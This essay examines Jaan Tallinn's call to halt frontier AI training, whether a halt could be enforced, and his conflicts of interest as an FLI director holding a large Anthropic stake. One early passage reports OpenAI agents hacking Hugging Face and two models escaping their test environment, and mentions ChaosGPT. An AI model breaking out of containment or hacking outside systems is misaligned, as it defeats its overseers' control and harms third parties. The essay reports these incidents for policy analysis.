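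Present systems offer some support for Amodei. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low, accepts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's models. But he objects that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that the same approach will work for much more powerful ones. Lifland doesn't expect anyone to learn how to make superintelligence safe with high confidence in the next year or two, even with AI's help.

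The most worrying evidence from 2026 comes from a test that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby describes two OpenAI models escaping from their test environment, probably in the same incident. The incident shows that a leading company failed to contain systems much weaker than the ones Tallinn fears. Aguirre went too far in concluding that the companies "have already lost control of their products", because a system can break out of a badly secured test without having hidden goals or being beyond recapture.

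An older objection is that dangerous AI would need a drive to preserve itself or do harm, and that nobody would be foolish enough to build one in. Tallinn attributed this view to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and answered with ChaosGPT, a 2023 experiment in which somebody gave an AI agent the goal of destroying humanity. The agent was harmless because it was incompetent. The example is a good reply to the claim that nobody would try, but it has no bearing on whether AI would develop such goals by accident.

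Tallinn would stop training until developers can show that it is safe, while Amodei would continue, with precautions, until he had reason to think it couldn't be safe. Because the science is so unsettled, the choice of default may matter more than any single piece of evidence.

### Whether anyone could enforce a halt

In 2023 Tallinn compared training a large model to enriching uranium. Both take a lot of energy and happen in a few conspicuous places, so governments can find them. Copying a finished model, like the spread of nuclear material, is much harder to control. He thought limits on computing power were a good place to start, and that American controls on chip exports to China had already made the job easier.

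That comparison is weaker now, because companies get more of their progress from reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches a model skills such as coding. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made this point in December against an OpenAI proposal to limit models partly by how well they predict text before that stage. He argued that such a limit would miss the later gains and could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model, but o3 is better at hard reasoning problems.

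Kaplan was criticising a cap, but a complete halt has a related problem. In its 2023 letter, FLI left companies free to adapt existing models. If a moratorium did the same, companies could keep making those models more capable through reinforcement learning. If it also banned adaptation, inspectors would have to find smaller training jobs, which can look much like ordinary use from outside a data centre. Press reports of the BBC interview don't make clear which version Tallinn wants.

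Inspection across borders is harder still. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* proposes auditing, and its notes list a device from the company Amodo Design for verifying computer use as the closest existing technology. This suggests that nobody has a finished system. Tallinn said in 2023 that China was not racing as intensely as the American companies, but that international agreements would become more important after about two years, and more than three have now passed. The United States and China have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but President Trump told the UN in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

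The failure of the 2023 letter is evidence that companies won't pause voluntarily, but it is much weaker evidence about a legal halt, since the US government has shown it can block a model's release at home. Lifland would use a national halt to open negotiations with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. This plan answers Amodei's worry about authoritarian states better than anything Tallinn is reported to have said in his interview. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and that the US lead over China is much shorter. A halt by the US alone could therefore gain some time, but probably not enough without the kind of international agreement Trump has rejected.

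## Can a donor, director and Anthropic investor leave the institute independent?

Tallinn's gifts to FLI are small and mostly old, so they give little reason to doubt its independence. His shares in Anthropic give much more reason for doubt, because FLI campaigns for laws that would change the company's value.

### How FLI describes his influence

The Future of Life Institute has rewritten the part of its finances page that deals with Tallinn. One version accompanies its accounts for 2024 and the other its accounts for 2025:

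| Subject | Page with 2024 accounts | Page with 2025 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Policy positions | The board and staff decide them | Staff develop them, and the board makes sure they fit the mission |
| Donors' influence | None, "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn" | None from any other donor; Tallinn is one of five directors, under the same conflict policy as the rest |
| Money from AI companies | Refused from Big Tech and from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence | The same, but with Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI named |

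The new wording makes the board sound less involved in policy and Tallinn less of a special case, but it doesn't prove that either is true. The directors have the same legal powers as before, and FLI still excludes Tallinn from its assurance about donors. FLI gives no reason for the change. The old sentence may have been clumsy, since a reader could think Tallinn's money bought him a say that he already has as a director. FLI may also have wanted to play down a connection that had become awkward.

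More importantly, both versions describe Tallinn as a donor and a director but not as a shareholder in Anthropic. Someone who reads the newer page learns that FLI refuses Anthropic's money, but not that one of its directors owns a large stake in the company. The stake is public, and the press regularly mentions it when Tallinn speaks about AI. But FLI uses this page to explain its conflicts of interest, and it leaves out Tallinn's largest one.

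### What the conflict policy covers

The Future of Life Institute's conflict policy sets out a procedure for when a director becomes aware of a potential conflict of interest, including a financial one. US charities usually require a director in that position to disclose the interest, then leave the room while the others discuss the matter and vote. If FLI does the same, Tallinn would have to stay out of a decision to fund research at Anthropic, for example.

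The policy makes two exceptions for directors who also serve at another nonprofit, neither of which covers shares in a company. Such a director doesn't have a conflict merely because both organisations seek money from the same donors or run a project together. Tallinn's seat at the Center for AI Safety is therefore not a conflict in itself.

It is much less clear how such a policy should apply to FLI's campaigns. Conflict rules work best for transactions, such as a contract, a salary or a grant, where it is obvious who gains. Almost any position FLI takes on AI could affect Anthropic's value a little. If Tallinn had to withdraw from all those discussions, he would miss most of the board's important business and have little reason to be a director, but if he never withdraws, the policy does nothing about the conflict that matters most. FLI doesn't explain on its finances page which discussions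 a director must withdraw from.

### From DeepMind to Anthropic

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought. His fear of AI probably came before the investment, because he took up the cause in 2009 and DeepMind was founded in 2010. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, instead traces the fear to the investment.

Kahn also names Tallinn as an early backer of OpenAI and reports that Tallinn's investment company owned just under 9 percent of Faculty, a London firm that builds AI systems for businesses and governments. Tallinn gave Faculty about $750,000 in cryptocurrency between 2018 and 2020 to fund work on problems such as bias and lack of transparency. So he was mixing gifts and investments before Anthropic existed. His gifts to Faculty were also larger than the gifts to FLI that public records connect to him.

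His AI holdings were modest then. One estimate put his fortune at $900 million in 2019, and the following year he said he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026) gives the stake's reported value as about $18 billion, some twenty times his estimated 2019 fortune. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November 2026, and *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) calls the flotation historic.

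The $18 billion figure is second-hand, and nobody can check it against the share price without knowing how many shares Tallinn holds. Unless he bought more later, it would mean that his original shares had risen at least 145-fold, even if he had supplied the whole $124 million himself. The figure is still plausible when compared with CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026), because the leader of the first round could well own almost as much as a founder. An error of a few billion dollars either way would not affect the question of independence.

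Tallinn has no seat on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis on the discussion site LessWrong, lists the six directors in office that October, with a seventh seat vacant, and he isn't among them. He could still be a board observer, who attends meetings without a vote, as Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor, once was. It's unclear whether Tallinn is one now, but his biographies mention only his investment, which is weak evidence that he isn't.

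### Whether FLI could accept his Anthropic money

FLI's ban on company money covers Anthropic "or any other AI company", but it doesn't mention those companies' shareholders. If Tallinn sold some Anthropic shares and gave FLI the proceeds, he would not break the rule as worded.

There is a sensible reason to treat the two kinds of gift differently. Anthropic could threaten to stop giving if FLI criticised it, and a company can't do that with a shareholder's personal donation. But the shareholder might still dislike the criticism, for the same financial reason. The form of the gift matters too:

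- If Tallinn gave cash from shares he had already sold, the price of Anthropic's shares would no longer affect the gift.
- If he gave the shares themselves, FLI would own part of a company that it grades and lobbies against, until it sold them.
- If he promised future gifts that rose and fell with Anthropic's share price, FLI would have a lasting interest in the company's success. His 2020 pledge worked like this, with ether in place of shares.

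A gift could also go to the Lightcone Foundation, which provides nearly all of FLI's income, and reach FLI as a grant from a related charity. The ban, as worded, would not stop that either.

FLI can't fix this by refusing money from every Anthropic shareholder. Dina reports that Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 share index on 21 December 2026, after which anyone who saves through a fund that tracks the index will own a small part of the company. FLI would need a threshold, such as refusing or publicly declaring gifts from people who hold more than a certain percentage of their wealth in AI companies. Tallinn would be far above any reasonable threshold, as would Musk, whose company is now on FLI's list of banned donors.

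This is hypothetical for now, since there is no sign that Tallinn has given FLI money from Anthropic shares, and most or all of his known gifts predate the investment. But FLI may need new donors within a few years, and settling the rule would be easier before someone offers the money.

### How serious the conflict is

FLI has a good case that the risk to its independence is small. Tallinn has one vote in five, and his seat is publicly known. FLI relies on money from Vitalik Buterin, so it could lose Tallinn's goodwill without having to close a programme, and it says Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. A director with a well-known interest may also do less harm than one with a hidden interest, because colleagues can discount what he tells them.

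This argument is stronger for votes than for persuasion. Tallinn could make FLI gentler with Anthropic without winning a vote. A colleague of twelve years might, without being asked, soften a sentence in a draft to spare him embarrassment, and no conflict-of-interest policy would catch that.

Critics can reply that a stake this large is a conflict of interest whatever Tallinn intends, and a simple calculation supports them. If FLI campaigned for a law that would cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, and raised the law's chance of passing by one percentage point, Tallinn's expected loss would be $18 billion × 0.1 × 0.01, or $18 million. That is nearly 30 times all the money the records connect to him at FLI. For the same reason, an American federal judge who owns even one share in a company may not hear its case. The rule applies to honest judges too, because nobody, including the judge, can tell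 how much the money matters.

Even if Tallinn plans to give most of the money away, he has a reason to want Anthropic to do well, because a higher share price means more for AI safety groups. But that reason is weaker than it sounds, because he could lose half of the $18 billion and still fund everything he funds now. At his 2024 rate of giving, about $51 million a year, the full amount would last some 350 years.

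Charity directors have a different role from judges, and charities often want directors who know an industry from the inside. But the comparison suggests that Tallinn could sell his Anthropic shares, or hand them to an independent trustee with instructions to sell, as soon as the terms of the flotation allow. That would deal with the conflict far more thoroughly than any procedure at FLI could.

Tallinn argues that investing gives a safety advocate a voice inside the company. Somebody was going to fund these companies, and an investor who worries about extinction may be better than one who doesn't. Such an investor can hear about problems early and raise them with people who have reason to listen. The stake also helps him outside the company, because a warning from someone with billions to lose is more newsworthy than the same warning from a campaigner. Headlines about his BBC interview called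 him an Anthropic investor or backer.

It is harder to show that Tallinn's voice as an investor has changed anything. He had a seat on DeepMind's board but lost it, and Google's parent company now owns the business. At Anthropic his formal power seems slight. According to loops, before the flotation a trust chose four of the seven directors, ordinary shareholders chose two, and holders of voting preferred shares, the kind early investors usually own, chose one. The trust's governing agreement isn't public. Investors can still talk to the chief executive informally, but so can many people who own no shares.

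Tallinn has had doubts about the strategy himself. In 2023 he voiced worries about Anthropic's training of ever newer models, and he has since gone further, calling for all such training to stop. He would not need to ask governments to halt Anthropic's work if his influence inside the company were enough to make it safe.

Moskovitz has had a similar experience. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a *New York Times* article in which he says he invested to promote safety. He now worries that Anthropic is advancing too quickly for society to control. He had attended board meetings as an observer, which suggests that even an investor with direct access may have little control over the pace. But neither Moskovitz nor Tallinn can know what the company would have done without him.

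### How FLI has treated Anthropic

If Tallinn's stake were protecting Anthropic, the AI Safety Index would be a natural place to look for signs of it. FLI produces this report card twice a year to put pressure on companies through their reputations. The 2026 summer edition covers nine companies in six areas, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), FLI developed it with an independent panel of technical and governance experts. The top three results, with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) for comparison, were:

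| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.01) |

Anthropic came first both times, but its lead over OpenAI shrank from 0.54 points to 0.38, based on the 2026 scores in eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI also took the lead in one area, risk assessment, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also found that Anthropic and three rivals had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

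Anthropic's first place could be a sign of bias, because it helps a company that sells itself on safety, especially four months before a flotation, though the C+ could count against that. Neither result is strong evidence about Tallinn, because outside experts did the grading and Anthropic may simply deserve to be slightly ahead of weak competitors. FLI presumably chose the experts and had a large part in deciding what they would measure, so bias could enter there. But helping Anthropic that way would take a board member a lot of effort, and the company still got only a C+.

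In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that it was racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. They also accused it of using its safety image to court investors and others. The organisers alleged that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it had lobbied to weaken safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

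The statement lists individuals, so it means little that FLI did not sign as an organisation. Tegmark, Aguirre and Jason Van Beek, FLI's head of government affairs, all signed with their FLI titles. So two of FLI's five directors publicly attacked a company in which a third director, Tallinn, has a fortune, when the attack was most likely to hurt the share price. That is strong evidence that Tallinn can't, or doesn't try to, stop FLI's leaders from criticising Anthropic.

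The Center for AI Safety organised the campaign and announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Tallinn also sits on the center's board, and has given it far more money than the records link to him at FLI. If he used his money to shield Anthropic, he would have had the most leverage there. The leaders of PauseAI, which he also funds, signed too, as did Huw Price, who founded the Cambridge centre with him.

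Tallinn was not among the 90 or so signatories on the first day. He may have signed later, since the list had grown to about 430 names by the following evening (Frank 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*). He may also have disagreed with the statement, or stayed out on legal advice, as a large shareholder might just before a company goes public. Any of these would explain his absence as well as a wish to protect his stake would.

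Tallinn's call for a halt to training probably runs against his financial interest. Investors in Anthropic are paying largely for models it has yet to build, and a halt would remove the growth they expect from those models. But Anthropic would keep its lead and save a great deal of money on training, so the loss might be smaller than it appears. His expected loss from demanding a halt is also small as long as governments are unlikely to impose one. If the demand raised the chance of a halt by a hundredth of a percentage point, and a halt would wipe out half his stake, the expected cost to him would be about $900,000, which is less than he gave to PauseAI in 2026.

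This conduct makes crude interference very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a milder effect, because nobody can observe what FLI would have done with a different fifth director. It might have joined the November campaign as an institution, singled out Anthropic in its lobbying, or acted exactly as it did. FLI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing when Tallinn discloses his Anthropic stake to the board and which discussions he leaves.
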